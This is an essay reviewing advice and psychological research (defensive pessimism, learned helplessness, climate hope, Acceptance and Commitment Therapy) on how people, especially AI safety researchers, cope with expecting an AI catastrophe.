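Barak argues that people who can't change the probability of doom, *X*, should focus on the 1 − *X* chance that it doesn't happen. He notes that Americans and Russians went about their lives during the Cold War, although a nuclear war could have killed them. He thinks people should take sensible precautions, such as wearing a seatbelt, and then put the danger out of their minds. Part of his own job is to lower *X*, and he thinks he does it better when he isn't worrying all the time. He expects smart, caring people to remain useful for decades, and believes this is a great time to be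 young and motivated.

Many readers objected to the title of Barak's post, "You will be OK". One pointed out that it is a claim of fact, while most of the post is about whether worrying does any good. Another proposed "act like you will be OK". On 1 January 2026 Barak added an explanation that he meant the title partly as a prediction, because he thought AI would most likely make most people's lives vastly better. He also meant it as a working hypothesis that people should live by even though things might go terribly wrong. He conceded that "I believe that you will most likely will be OK", followed by advice to act on that assumption, would have been more accurate, but he kept the shorter title.

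Other critics thought Barak had answered the wrong fear. One said young people often asked them what to study, and the only honest reply was "I don't know, things are changing too fast". A commenter who worked at MIRI said the uncertainty itself caused the dread. Someone born into a bad economy can at least plan for it, the commenter argued, but young people today can't tell whether AI will replace a few percent of jobs or nearly all of them, and the experts they would normally trust disagree. Barak first thought the commenter meant extinction, and answered that AI would probably turn out well or badly for nearly everyone together. After the commenter explained again, Barak agreed that he had addressed only some of people's worries, and "maybe not the most important part".

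They then found that they disagreed about politics more than about AI. Barak expected voters, who have far more influence than English factory workers had in the 1700s, to insist on sharing the gains. The MIRI employee was much more pessimistic about governments, companies and citizens. Another commenter added that new technologies have brought benefits in the long run, but wages may take decades to recover, which is little comfort to someone looking for a first job.

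The MIRI employee also objected that Barak was making millions from what might be humanity's biggest mistake while telling its victims to cheer up. A young reader compared him to someone on a hill telling villagers on the beach not to worry about a tsunami. Barak acknowledged his material comfort and said that older professors have always been more settled than students. But he thought there was no hill when it came to extinction, and that he stood at most on "a 2 inch mound of sand". This is a fair reply about extinction, but not about unemployment. His stake in OpenAI is a good reason to check his optimism against other people's, but it matters less to the question of whether constant worry is useful, which readers can judge without trusting him.

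Mahajan said that his essay had not been a statement of resignation. He intended "to win in worlds where winning is possible", and thought people could take the danger to heart and still be productive and happy. Barak agreed and added that this was easier for him because he thought things would probably be fine.

### What depends on the forecast?

Mahajan and Barak could agree because much of the advice does not depend on how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. Sabien, Duleba, Bloom, Mahajan and Barak all advise people to enjoy what is good now, to act where they have some influence, and not to let fear run their lives.

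This overlap led one reader to wonder whether believers mean what they say. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* introduces a magazine article based on interviews with people who expect superintelligence soon and are calm about it. The reader found the changes they had made to their lives mundane for people who expected the end of the world, but also suggested innocent explanations. People may not feel free to behave strangely when nobody else does, they may be unsure enough to keep their options open, or holidays and time with children may be the best things there are.

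Other advice does change with the forecast. Duleba asks readers to mourn a future they no longer expect, but someone with a p(doom) of 10% still expects that future. How much to save for later also depends on *X*, which Barak's rule leaves out. Suppose a student can take a trip now, or put the money towards something worth three times as much to them in thirty years. Waiting is worth 3 × (1 − *X*) times as much as the trip, so it is the better choice only if *X*, the chance of dying in a catastrophe first, is below two-thirds. A student who follows Barak's rule and considers only the worlds where people survive will always wait. At a 10% risk, the later reward needs to be only about 1.1 times as large as the trip to justify waiting, so the rule does little harm. At Bloom's estimate of 90–95%, the reward would have to be 10 to 20 times as large, and Duleba's advice to be "more grasshopper,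 less ant", mixing work and play instead of saving the play for retirement, makes good sense.

*Dying with Whimsy* (2026) expects AI to transform everything within one to four years and puts the chance of doom at 50%. Its author once believed in stoicism, delayed gratification and saving hard to retire early, but now tells readers to travel, sing karaoke and wear cat ears. Because things may turn out fine, readers are also told to do any useful work they can without burning out, avoid physical danger and keep their morals. At even odds, a delayed reward has to be twice as large as an immediate one to be worth waiting for, so the estimate supports having more fun now but not spending everything. Most of the suggestions are cheap enough to suit people who expect a long life too.

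A commenter on the essay found the attitude healthy but worried that talking about doom "as if it is nearly-certain" was counterproductive, particularly when emotional advice depends on the prediction. The author puts the odds at 50:50, but the title and the line "Life may be very short" are easier to remember than that number. The commenter wanted people to learn to work well whatever they think the odds are, since the forecast may change. Advice that depends on a high p(doom) also gives people a reason to keep their estimate high. Bloom has felt drawn to a high estimate himself. He finds uncertainty harder to bear than concluding that doom is certain, and he suspects that bad news would hurt less if he had no hope left to lose.

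## Does expecting failure sustain effort or drain it?

Research is mixed on whether people who expect to fail will keep working hard. Some anxious people do their best work when they set low expectations and rehearse what could go wrong so they can prepare for it, a strategy psychologists call defensive pessimism. But people and animals that have been through bad events they couldn't control often show learned helplessness, meaning they stop trying even when trying would now help.

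### Worrying as preparation

*Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation* (Norem, 2008) gives the example of Sarah, an anxious traveller preparing for a business trip. Sarah imagines getting stuck in traffic and the airline losing the suitcase that holds her suit and her presentation. So she leaves early and packs a spare suit and a second copy of the presentation in her hand luggage. Her worrying helps because each mishap she imagines suggests a precaution she can take.

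In Norem and Cantor's *Defensive pessimism* (1986), people who used this strategy did worse at a task when the experimenters encouraged them to expect success than when they kept their low expectations. In a companion paper by Norem and Cantor (1986), optimists softened the blow of a poor result afterwards, while defensive pessimists seemed to have used their low expectations to cushion themselves beforehand.

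Ten years later, Spencer and Norem had people prepare for a task by picturing things going wrong, picturing only good outcomes, or relaxing. Defensive pessimists did best after picturing things going wrong. Other experiments in Norem's review found that optimists who prefer not to think ahead do worse if they have to imagine possible outcomes first. Cheering up defensive pessimists improved their mood but hurt their performance. The review gives the direction of these results but not their size.

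Defensive pessimism may have drawbacks. In an early study, defensive pessimists had slightly lower grades than optimists by their third year of college and reported more stress. But the researchers hadn't allowed for how stressed the students were to begin with. A later study also compared defensive pessimists with students who were just as anxious but didn't use the strategy. Over the college years, the defensive pessimists' self-esteem rose almost to the optimists' level, while that of the other anxious students fell. The researchers didn't assign students to a strategy, so the two anxious groups may have differed in other ways.

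Low expectations alone don't seem to produce the benefit. *Psychometric characteristics and factorial structures of the Defensive Pessimism Questionnaire* notes that ordinary pessimists also expect the worst but tend to be passive, while defensive pessimists reflect and plan.

Defensive pessimists also usually have good records, so their gloomy forecasts tend to be wrong. For this reason, *Understanding the role of stress, personality and coping on learning motivation*, a survey of university students, looked only at pessimists who were very satisfied with their courses, since a dissatisfied student's low expectations might simply have been realistic. Yudkowsky thinks his low expectations are realistic too, and nobody has a record of surviving superintelligence that would suggest otherwise. The studies also used tasks that people could do something about, such as exams and puzzles.

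The research therefore has little bearing on expecting extinction, but it does apply to much of a safety researcher's ordinary work. A researcher who worries that a model saw the test questions during training can check, whereas picturing everyone dying doesn't suggest specific tasks like that. The 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore falls in between, because the threat was large and mostly outside people's control but the precautions were small and specific. Defensive pessimists there worried about SARS more than optimists did, but they also took more of the precautions that health authorities recommended.

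Barak's "You will be OK" might unsettle a reader who relies on worry to prepare. However, Barak was reassuring readers about the world, not about how they would do at a task, as the experimenters did.

### What dogs and rats learn about control

Research on helplessness began by accident, when graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania found that dogs given 64 shocks, each paired with a tone, later failed to escape shocks in a different box, although they only had to jump over a low hurdle. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes how Seligman and Maier looked for the cause in 1967.

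They compared three groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was paired with one in the first and received the same shocks, which stopped when its partner pressed the panel, so it had no control over them. The third group received no shocks. Later, in the box with the hurdle, the dogs that had been able to stop the shocks learned to escape as well as the dogs that had never been shocked. The dogs without control failed to learn. Since both shocked groups had received the same shocks, the shocks alone couldn't explain the difference.

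Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that their actions didn't matter. Their definition of control compares two probabilities:

control = P(outcome if the animal acts) − P(outcome if it does not act)

If the difference is zero for every possible action, the animal has no control. If it is negative for some action, the animal can get the outcome by not taking that action.

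In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation. They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events, and that animals learn that they have control. Baratta and colleagues set out the evidence, most of it from rats that could stop tail shocks by turning a wheel. Long exposure to shock strongly activates a group of serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which makes the rat more fearful and less likely to escape. If the rat can stop the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells.

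Experimenters tested this by switching off the prefrontal region in rats that could stop the shocks. The rats turned the wheel as well as before, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that had had no control. Activating the region in rats that couldn't stop the shocks protected them from becoming passive. The protection came from the brain registering control, whether or not the rat had any.

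If people work in a similar way, a researcher who lies in bed after bad news may just be having the default reaction, without having concluded that nothing can be done. In the early animal experiments, that reaction wore off in two or three days. A similar pattern in people would support Bloom's advice that newly frightened people give themselves time. It would also mean that they need experience of an action that works more than they need an argument against despair.

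Experience of controlling one problem may help with a different one later. Rats that had learned to stop shocks coped better when another rat defeated them a week later in a room on a different floor. When rats learned control in adolescence, the protection lasted into adulthood. A researcher who regularly solves small problems might therefore cope better with an unsolvable one.

However, a sense of control also kept dogs trying when it was useless. Dogs that had once had control kept pressing the panel after it no longer did anything, and they pressed it more than dogs that had never received a shock.

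These experiments are also far removed from the situation the essays describe. Psychologists have produced helplessness in people with loud noises and unsolvable anagrams, but these are mild and brief compared with years of expecting extinction. Nearly all the work on the brain used male rats. When researchers tested females, being able to stop the shocks didn't protect them, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel as a habit, which uses a different brain circuit. When experimenters pushed the females towards using the circuit that tracks whether an action works, control protected them too.

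### Multiplying chance by value

Expectancy-value theory, a family of theories about motivation, makes a simpler prediction. In its basic form:

motivation = expectancy × value

Expectancy is the chance a person gives to success, and value is how much they want it. If expectancy is zero, the product of the two is zero no matter how much they want to succeed, which is the fatalist's position. If expectancy is tiny, a large enough value can still make the product large, as *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* argues.

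In the 1950s the psychologist John Atkinson proposed a version for tests of skill. He assumed that people take more pride in succeeding at harder tasks, and set the value of success at 1 − *P*, where *P* is the chance of success. For people who want success more than they fear failure, motivation is then proportional to *P* × (1 − *P*). It peaks when the chance of success is 50% and is about 25 times lower when the chance is 1%.

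The same expression gives the slope of Yudkowsky's logistic success curve when progress is measured in natural log odds. Someone whose motivation followed Atkinson's formula would therefore most want to work when a little more progress adds the most to the chance of survival. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked nearer to 50%, which is close to this pattern. But pride isn't the main reason people want humanity to survive, so the value they place on survival shouldn't shrink as it becomes more likely.

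There is some evidence that people don't multiply chance by value when they think about extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's top priority. Having some participants first answer the same question about the death of a city of a million people lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no significant effect on how people ranked extinction against problems such as healthcare and homelessness. A 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value, tested with 568 people, didn't change their priorities either. These were members of the public judging what society should do, and people who have practised expected-value reasoning for years may respond differently. Still, a researcher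 may accept the expected-value argument for their work without being motivated by it.

In Gabriele Oettingen's research on mental contrasting, people imagine a wish coming true and then think about what stands in the way. Oettingen found that this strengthens commitment when people expect to succeed and weakens it when they don't. People who only daydream about success, or only brood on the obstacles, don't adjust their commitment to their expectations.

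This helps people choose between projects by dropping the ones that won't work. But if someone thinks success is very unlikely, contrasting humanity's survival with everything in its way, as Bloom's habit of looking at the danger encourages, should weaken their commitment, even though the stakes may justify carrying on. The exercise would probably serve them better if they applied it to something they have a fair chance of achieving, such as getting an AI company to adopt a particular test.

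### Hope and doubt about the climate

Climate change offers the closest evidence from outside the laboratory, because many people worry about it for years and can do little about it alone. A December 2013 survey of 1,310 Americans, which excluded people who were sure that global warming wasn't happening, distinguished two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt. Constructive doubt is doubt that people will do what is needed, while fatalistic doubt is the belief that nothing they do could help.

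The table shows how each belief related to support for climate policies and to willingness to take political action, such as signing a petition. The figures are standardised regression coefficients. A coefficient of 0.20 means that people one standard deviation higher on the belief were 0.20 standard deviations higher on the outcome, after allowing for the other three beliefs.

| Belief | Example | Policy support | Willingness to act |
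|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of it | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late | −0.25 | −0.29 |

People who held one of the two passive beliefs tended to hold the other, with a correlation of 0.64. The link between constructive hope and willingness to act was stronger among people with more constructive doubt. On these figures, active people differ from passive ones more in whether they think human action matters than in whether they feel optimistic.

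In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not try very hard to solve alignment, which is constructive doubt. His "0%" sounds fatalistic, though he didn't mean it literally.

The survey can't show that fatalism makes people passive. People who don't want to act may adopt fatalism as an excuse. Some of the fatalistic statements, such as one that humans can't fight Mother Nature, would also appeal to people who doubt that humans are warming the planet. Respondents also reported what they would do if someone they respected asked them to, not what they had done.

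Geiger, Dwyer and Swim's *Hopium or empowering hope?* combined 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change. Engagement included intentions and support for policies as well as action. More hopeful people were slightly more engaged, with an average correlation of 0.18, but this depended on what they were hopeful about. The correlation was 0.40 for hope about actions they could take themselves, alone or with others, and −0.40 for hope based on the idea that climate change wasn't a serious problem or would solve itself. All the purely correlational studies measured hope and engagement at the same time, so acting may have made people hopeful rather than the reverse.

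Experiments that tried to raise hope had much weaker results. The average effect on engagement was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to put the typical person who got a hopeful message ahead of about 53% of those who didn't. Messages that society could solve the problem had an effect of 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Messages about what the reader could personally contribute had a larger effect, 0.18, but only two experiments tested them and the result was just short of significance. Two longer programmes, such as training courses, had an effect of 0.49, but these were probably the two experiments in the collection that had no control group and compared people only with their own earlier answers.

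When one outlying study is excluded, the experiments that raised hope the most did not raise engagement more than the others. This suggests that raising hope isn't what gets people to act. But only three of the 24 experiments measured engagement later, and only one study in the whole collection sampled climate activists, the group most like the writers of the essays. Hope might help committed people keep working for years even if it does little to engage a member of the public on the day they read a message.

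Some committed people act without hope. When researchers asked people at a climate march what gave them hope, a common answer was that they had none and had come out of duty. Others said they had felt hopeless until they arrived and saw the crowd.

### Does pessimism about AI lead to action?

The most direct experiments on AI concern jobs. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, after allowing for political and social differences. Because this was only a correlation, the researchers also ran experiments with 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the US. Participants who read that AI would replace workers were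 less willing to engage politically with the future of AI than those who read that it would create jobs.

The survey data date from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. The experiments are better evidence, but they compared bad news with good news, so part of the gap may come from good news making people more willing to take part. They also measured willingness, not action. In LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests telling people that AI's future is not predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it. That message addresses fatalism more than pessimism, which fits the climate survey.

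Other studies found pessimism about AI alongside support for government action. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, the 37.5% of respondents who expected AI to do broad economic harm favoured taxing and regulating it. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government intervention. These findings don't contradict the experiments, since someone can want the government to regulate AI and still doubt that their own involvement would help.

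Coleman and colleagues found a similar split in views on human extinction. In one of their surveys, 92.4% of 185 Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. Another 251 rated how much different groups could reduce it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments averaged 5.78 and ordinary citizens 3.04.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority, though agreeing takes no effort. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. The question asked about the risk if AI development continued unimpeded, so a high estimate didn't imply that nothing could be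 done. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested which messages mobilise the public, and extinction was the weakest theme among its 1,063 respondents. None of these studies followed people who work on AI risk to see whether the gloomier ones did more or less.

### Does a smaller goal restore control?

Yudkowsky, Sabien and others advise people to define success as something they can achieve even if humanity dies. In the expectancy-value formula, this replaces a tiny expectancy with a reasonable one. But if the smaller goal matters only because it helps humanity survive, its value shrinks to match. Suppose a researcher has a 60% chance of building a useful monitoring tool, and the tool would raise the chance of survival by one in 600,000. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, so by the formula this researcher is as motivated as one who thinks only about survival and believes their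 career has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference.

The change can therefore help in two ways. People may be bad at multiplying probability by value, so that a 60% chance of something modest motivates them more than a one-in-a-million chance of something enormous. Coleman and colleagues' results make this plausible. Or people may come to value the contribution for its own sake, as Yudkowsky encourages them to when he talks about dignity.

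Research on control suggests that people must also be able to tell that their action worked. A researcher can't observe a one-in-a-million change in humanity's chances, or a dignity point, which is an estimate of the same quantity. But they can see whether a tool catches a misbehaving model. If it catches 70% of test cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, they can see what difference their work made. By this reasoning, finished experiments and students taught should do more for a person's sense of control than a tally of dignity points. Sabien's standard of having done one's best is also within a person's control, but it gives less feedback because nobody else can confirm it.

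Small contributions seem to make some people feel better. *A randomized controlled trial of the effect of a nature-based intervention* tested a programme for teenagers worried about the climate, and one participant said in an interview that it felt "like I am doing my part to save the world". The remark describes a feeling and doesn't show that the teenager went on to do more.

Attainable goals can also draw people towards whatever is easiest. *Hope and Fear*, a survey of about 430 older adolescents in Northern California, found that 80% believed their own actions influenced climate change. The most common action, reported by 72%, was choosing not to buy a certain product. Only 25% had joined a protest and 18% an environmental organisation outside college, although 86% thought collective action would help. Believing that they made a difference didn't lead most of these students to the more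 demanding options, though the survey doesn't show that shopping choices replaced protests.

An AI researcher could make the same mistake by steadily publishing papers that nobody needs. Finishing each paper would feel like control, as pressing the panel may have felt to the dogs after it stopped working. To notice the mistake, the researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the papers. Seligman and Maier's definition of control requires this comparison, which a list of completed work doesn't provide.

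## How close is this to Acceptance and Commitment Therapy?

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* says that the ideal way out of despair is to change one's own psychology, but that hardly anyone manages it. Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT), a form of psychotherapy that Steven Hayes, Kirk Strosahl and Kelly Wilson set out in a 1999 book, tries to teach something similar. It aims at psychological flexibility, the ability to act on one's values while having painful thoughts and feelings.

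Wilson (2021), in *Values centred Interventions In ACT*, explains that behaviour therapy, like medicine, aims to reduce suffering. Its practitioners usually judge a treatment by how much it reduces patients' complaints. This makes sense if healthy people normally suffer little, an idea that ACT's three founders called the "assumption of healthy normality" and rejected. Their approach suits people who expect an AI catastrophe, since dread is a fairly normal response to believing that one's family will be killed.

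### Why not argue with the thought?

ACT doesn't require a recurring thought such as "we are all going to die" to be false. In standard cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), patients learn to examine the evidence for such a thought, but a researcher may have done that for years and still believe it.

Hayes, Luoma and colleagues (2006), in *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, use a theory of language to give more general reasons for not trying to change a thought's content. A small child knows that a nickel is larger than a dime, and later learns that it is worth less. The child then treats the coins differently, although they haven't changed. The same ability to relate things through words lets an adult plan for 2030, but it also means that a sentence about 2030 can upset them. People can't give up this ability, and learning something new doesn't erase old associations. Arguing with a thought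 tends to attach more ideas to it and make it more important.

On this theory, the trouble comes from "cognitive fusion", letting words govern behaviour too rigidly. A person fused with the thought "life is hopeless" responds as if their life really were hopeless. Fusion encourages people to avoid painful feelings even when doing so is harmful. For example, a researcher who skips every meeting about forecasts may feel better that afternoon but miss something they needed to know.

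Hayes and colleagues also cite studies in which challenging people's thoughts added little to the rest of cognitive therapy. This is a weak reason to prefer ACT, because Hayes and colleagues were promoting it as a rival treatment, and CBT works well whether or not challenging thoughts is what helps.

### One thought, six processes

Suppose a researcher who tests AI models for deceptive behaviour thinks "we are all going to die and my work is useless" most mornings, then spends an hour reading other people's forecasts. Hayes and colleagues describe six overlapping processes a therapist could use with them.

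The first is acceptance. The researcher notices the dread and lets it stay while they open the test results, instead of reading forecasts until it fades, as they normally would. They accept the dread so that they can get on with something they care about, not to enjoy it or prove that they can bear it.

Cognitive defusion loosens the hold that words have on a person. The researcher might say "I am having the thought that my work is useless", or repeat "useless" aloud until it is only a noise. *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy in a Low-Income Country in Sub-Saharan Africa* gives a question a therapist could ask next: if the researcher lets this thought guide what they do that day, does that take them towards the life they want or away from it?

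Being present means paying attention to what is happening now without judging it. The researcher has a model's answer on the screen and can decide whether it is deceptive.

The process called "self as context" means seeing oneself as the person who notices thoughts, whatever those thoughts are. The researcher has had this gloomy thought on many mornings and hopeful ones on others, and the same person noticed both. They can then treat "I am someone who failed to save the world" as one more thought, which they don't have to defend or live up to.

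The therapist also asks about values, meaning how the researcher wants to act. The researcher might say they want to be honest and protect people. If they say only that a good person would want to protect people, the therapist keeps asking, because a value has to be the person's own choice.

Committed action turns the values into things to do. The researcher plans to check twenty answers before lunch and to report the worst ones even if that delays a release. The thought may well return around the fifth answer, and they can respond the same way again.

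*Aspects of acceptance* links four of these processes to the various things scientists call acceptance. The other two, values and committed action, are what separate ACT from Ladish's picture of a patient who has decided to stop fighting.

### A direction and a destination

In ACT, a value is a quality of action that a person can show at any moment but never finish. Carlile, Link and colleagues compare living by a value to travelling west, which a person can do forever. A goal is more like reaching a town. A researcher who values protecting people can act on that value today, even if they may fail at a goal such as persuading an AI company to adopt a test.

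The Association for Contextual Behavioral Science, an organisation for ACT researchers and therapists, lists "confusion of goals with values" among the problems that the therapy addresses. Humanity's survival is a goal, and a researcher who has only that goal will think a day's work was worth nothing unless humanity survives. If the researcher also values protecting people, they can see some worth in the day's work itself.

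This may sound like cheating, since anybody who values protecting people presumably wants them to end up protected. Strohl made much the same complaint about Sabien's advice to judge oneself by effort. ACT therapists partly avoid the problem by also setting short-, medium- and long-term goals with the client. Failing at a goal still counts as failing, but it doesn't show that the client was wrong to head in that direction.

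### What would a therapist make of dignity points?

Yudkowsky and the founders of ACT both direct people towards something they can do now, even when what they most want is out of reach. Both also expect people to go on caring about what they may lose. Yudkowsky saw no need to stop regretting the loss of the planet, and an ACT therapist wouldn't ask people to give up that regret.

However, Yudkowsky's proposal starts from a forecast, and ACT doesn't. The researcher could do every exercise above with a p(doom) of 15% or 99%, and wouldn't need a new approach to life if the number changed. ACT therefore avoids a problem with some of the essays, whose advice depends on a bleak forecast and so gives people a reason to keep their forecast bleak.

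Yudkowsky also counts dignity points, which an ACT therapist would probably treat as one more standard to fail by. "My work is useless" could easily become "I haven't earned a single dignity point", which hurts in the same way and may be just as effective at keeping the researcher from working. *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy in a Low-Income Country in Sub-Saharan Africa* gives "I must not make a mistake" as an example of a rule that people become fused with, and "I must add to humanity's log odds" could become such a rule for a conscientious person.

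In *Don't Chase Mood. Build a Life* (2026), Hayes, one of the founders, recommends keeping track of what one does but warns against constantly checking whether one feels better yet. He bases this on a small study from 1980 in which depressed clients received prompts through the day to record either their mood or their pleasant activities. Recording activities improved mood notably more than recording mood increased activities. A researcher could note each evening whether they had done something careful or honest that day.

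Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the score is needed because a person can be careful, honest and protective while building something that protects nobody. ACT has a check on this, called workability, which means asking whether an action serves the person's values. But a therapist has no special knowledge of which alignment projects work, so a researcher who wants to reduce the risk still needs an estimate of what would reduce it. It seems sensible to use log odds, or better still plain probability, to choose a project, and values to get through an ordinary day.

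Another difference is that in ACT the client chooses the aim, whereas in the dignity post everyone has the same one, humanity's survival. An ACT client who decides to leave AI safety and teach music may be doing very well. In ACT, AI_WAIFU, for whom "dignity" felt like giving up, could pick another word. This freedom is good for clients, but it means an organisation can't count on ACT to keep its researchers.

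Some of the other essays come closer to ACT than the dignity post does. Bloom and Duleba, for example, let painful feelings come without fighting them. Soares is further from ACT. He wanted people to adjust how grim they felt to suit the task, whereas Hayes and colleagues think it is harmful to treat managing emotions as a main goal and a measure of living well. The reader who couldn't detach on command might find ACT easier, since it lets people work while they still feel grim.

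Yudkowsky's advice on staying sane differs from ACT in its theory of the mind. He refuses to picture himself having a breakdown because he thinks such pictures work as plans. Hayes and colleagues hold that thoughts and feelings lead to actions only in certain contexts, and that people can learn to change those contexts. An ACT therapist would tell him to let the picture come, look at it and carry on with what he was doing. The experiments on regulating emotion give some support to the therapist's approach, because people who tried not to think about what upset them did slightly worse.

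### Does defusion distort the forecast?

A community that prizes accurate beliefs has good reason to be wary of defusion because, as Hayes and colleagues write, it usually makes a thought less believable without immediately making it less frequent. Oppo, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) combined the laboratory studies in *Defusion techniques on self-referential thought in laboratory-based experimental research* and found that defusion made negative thoughts about oneself seem less believable and cause less discomfort. Repeating a word aloud reduced believability more than other techniques did.

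Repeating a word until it becomes a noise is welcome if the thought is "I am no good". It is less welcome if the thought is "this model may be deceiving us" and the evidence supports it, because people can do this with "deceiving" whether or not the model is deceptive. ACT's founders also use workability as their criterion of truth, so they count a statement as true if it serves the purpose at hand. Most LessWrong users would say this tests whether a belief is useful, and would insist on judging separately whether it is true.

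The conflict may be smaller in practice. "We are all going to die and my work is useless" combines a forecast with a judgment of the researcher's own work, and the judgment is much closer to the negative thoughts about oneself used in the experiments. A researcher can treat the judgment as just a thought and still weigh the forecast seriously when planning the year's research. The experiments don't show whether defusion would also lower someone's p(doom).

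### How well does the therapy work?

*A cross-cultural incremental effects meta-analysis of acceptance and commitment therapy for depression* (Borgogna, Owen and colleagues, 2026) combined 263 studies with 21,830 participants. When ACT targeted depression, it beat waiting lists and similar passive comparisons by 1.10 standard deviations, so the average person who got ACT ended up less depressed than about 86% of those who were waiting. When the comparison group also got some kind of help, the advantage was 0.35 standard deviations, so the average person who got ACT ended up less depressed than about 64% of that group. Better studies found weaker effects, and in the United States and Canada ACT did only modestly better than the comparisons.

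Depression also fell by 0.61 standard deviations relative to passive comparison groups when the therapists were treating something else. This fits the founders' view that people can improve a mood without targeting it directly. But Hayes acknowledges in his article that other good therapies might do the same, and that few have enough trials to check.

ACT may have little or no advantage over established treatments. *Efficacy and acceptability of third-wave psychotherapies in the treatment of depression* compared ACT and several newer relatives of CBT with CBT, and found no difference in how well they worked. This evidence gives a researcher who already has a good CBT therapist little reason to switch. The main argument for ACT is that it doesn't depend on finding a flaw in the frightening thought.

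Depression scores don't show whether people get more done. Hayes and colleagues report a trial that comes closer to measuring this. It gave 90 workers nine hours of ACT, nine hours of training in removing sources of stress at work, or a place on a waiting list. Three months later, the ACT group had better mental health than both other groups. The ACT and training groups had both made more changes to reduce stress at work. Greater psychological flexibility accounted for ACT's effect on mental health but not for those changes. In another study, call-centre workers with more flexibility made fewer computer errors over the following year, but they were doing a job they could do successfully.

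Laboratory studies have tested persistence more directly, but only over short periods. In one, 32 students got a 90-minute session on acceptance and defusion, training in standard pain management, or a general discussion of pain. They then held a hand in very cold water. The acceptance group rated the pain much as the others did but kept their hands in significantly longer. In another study, with 40 people, those who had spent 20 minutes on acceptance, defusion and values were more willing to continue after reporting very high pain. ACT can evidently help people persist through pain, but these studies did not test whether it helps them persist at something that will probably fail.

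### Refugees in Uganda

The most relevant trial involved people whose troubles were real and mostly beyond their control. *Guided self-help to reduce psychological distress in South Sudanese female refugees* (Tol, Leku and colleagues, 2020) tested Self-Help Plus, a World Health Organization course based on ACT, in a settlement in northern Uganda. The 694 women in the trial had fled a war, and many still lived with poverty, violence at home or both. People there already had a word for their distress that translates as "overthinking".

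The researchers randomly assigned 14 villages to either the course plus usual care or usual care alone. Usual care included a talk with a community health worker about overthinking. In the course, groups of 20 to 30 women met for two hours a week over five weeks and listened to recordings. They practised slow breathing, naming a strong feeling and then returning to what they were doing, living by their values, being kind to themselves and making room for difficult emotions. They also received an illustrated book. The facilitators had no formal mental health training.

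Distress ran from 0 to 24 on the scale that the researchers used. The table shows the average scores that Tol and colleagues report.

| When | Course | Usual care | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 16.5 | 16.8 | |
| One week after | 10.4 | 13.5 | 0.72 |
| Three months after | 10.5 | 12.0 | 0.26 |

The effect shrank mostly because the women in the other villages kept improving while those who took the course stayed about where they were. At three months, the women who took the course also had less difficulty with everyday activities than the others, and fewer had become clearly more distressed since the start (9.1% compared with 16.0%). The course seems to have brought relief sooner and protected some women from getting worse, though nobody followed them beyond three months.

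The results give less support to the theory behind the course. The course raised psychological flexibility at first, but by three months the groups no longer differed significantly on this measure. Something else may explain why the women still felt better. Meeting twenty neighbours every week could have helped by itself, and the trial had no group that met without learning ACT.

The women's circumstances didn't have to improve for the course to help, which is encouraging for people who expect an AI catastrophe. But the women needed to cope with the war in South Sudan, which nobody had asked them to end, whereas a safety researcher is also trying to prevent the catastrophe.

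### Patients with advanced cancer

Trials with dying patients test whether ACT helps when the frightening forecast is accurate. Macías, Lara-Merín and López-Pinar (2026), in *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT) in End-of-Life Care*, combined 13 studies with 1,109 participants. Six were randomised trials, one of them in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and five in advanced cancer:

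| Cancer | Patients | Planned ACT sessions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metastatic breast | 236 | 6, by phone or online | Support and health information by phone |
| Advanced lung | 160 | 4 | Usual care |
| Late-stage ovarian | 47 | 12 | CBT-style treatment |
| Advanced gastrointestinal | 40 | 6, by phone or online | Support and health information by phone |
| Various advanced cancers | 40 | 8 | Supportive conversation |

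Across all the controlled studies, patients who received ACT scored 0.44 standard deviations better than the comparison groups on quality of life, 0.62 better on anxiety and 0.58 better on depression. One to nine months later, the advantage was 0.56 for quality of life, 0.40 for anxiety and 0.35 for depression, though the anxiety and depression figures come from only two comparisons. Macías and colleagues call all the comparison groups active, but several received only usual care, so these effects probably overstate ACT's advantage over another therapy. The quality-of-life results varied widely between studies, and patients reported every outcome themselves.

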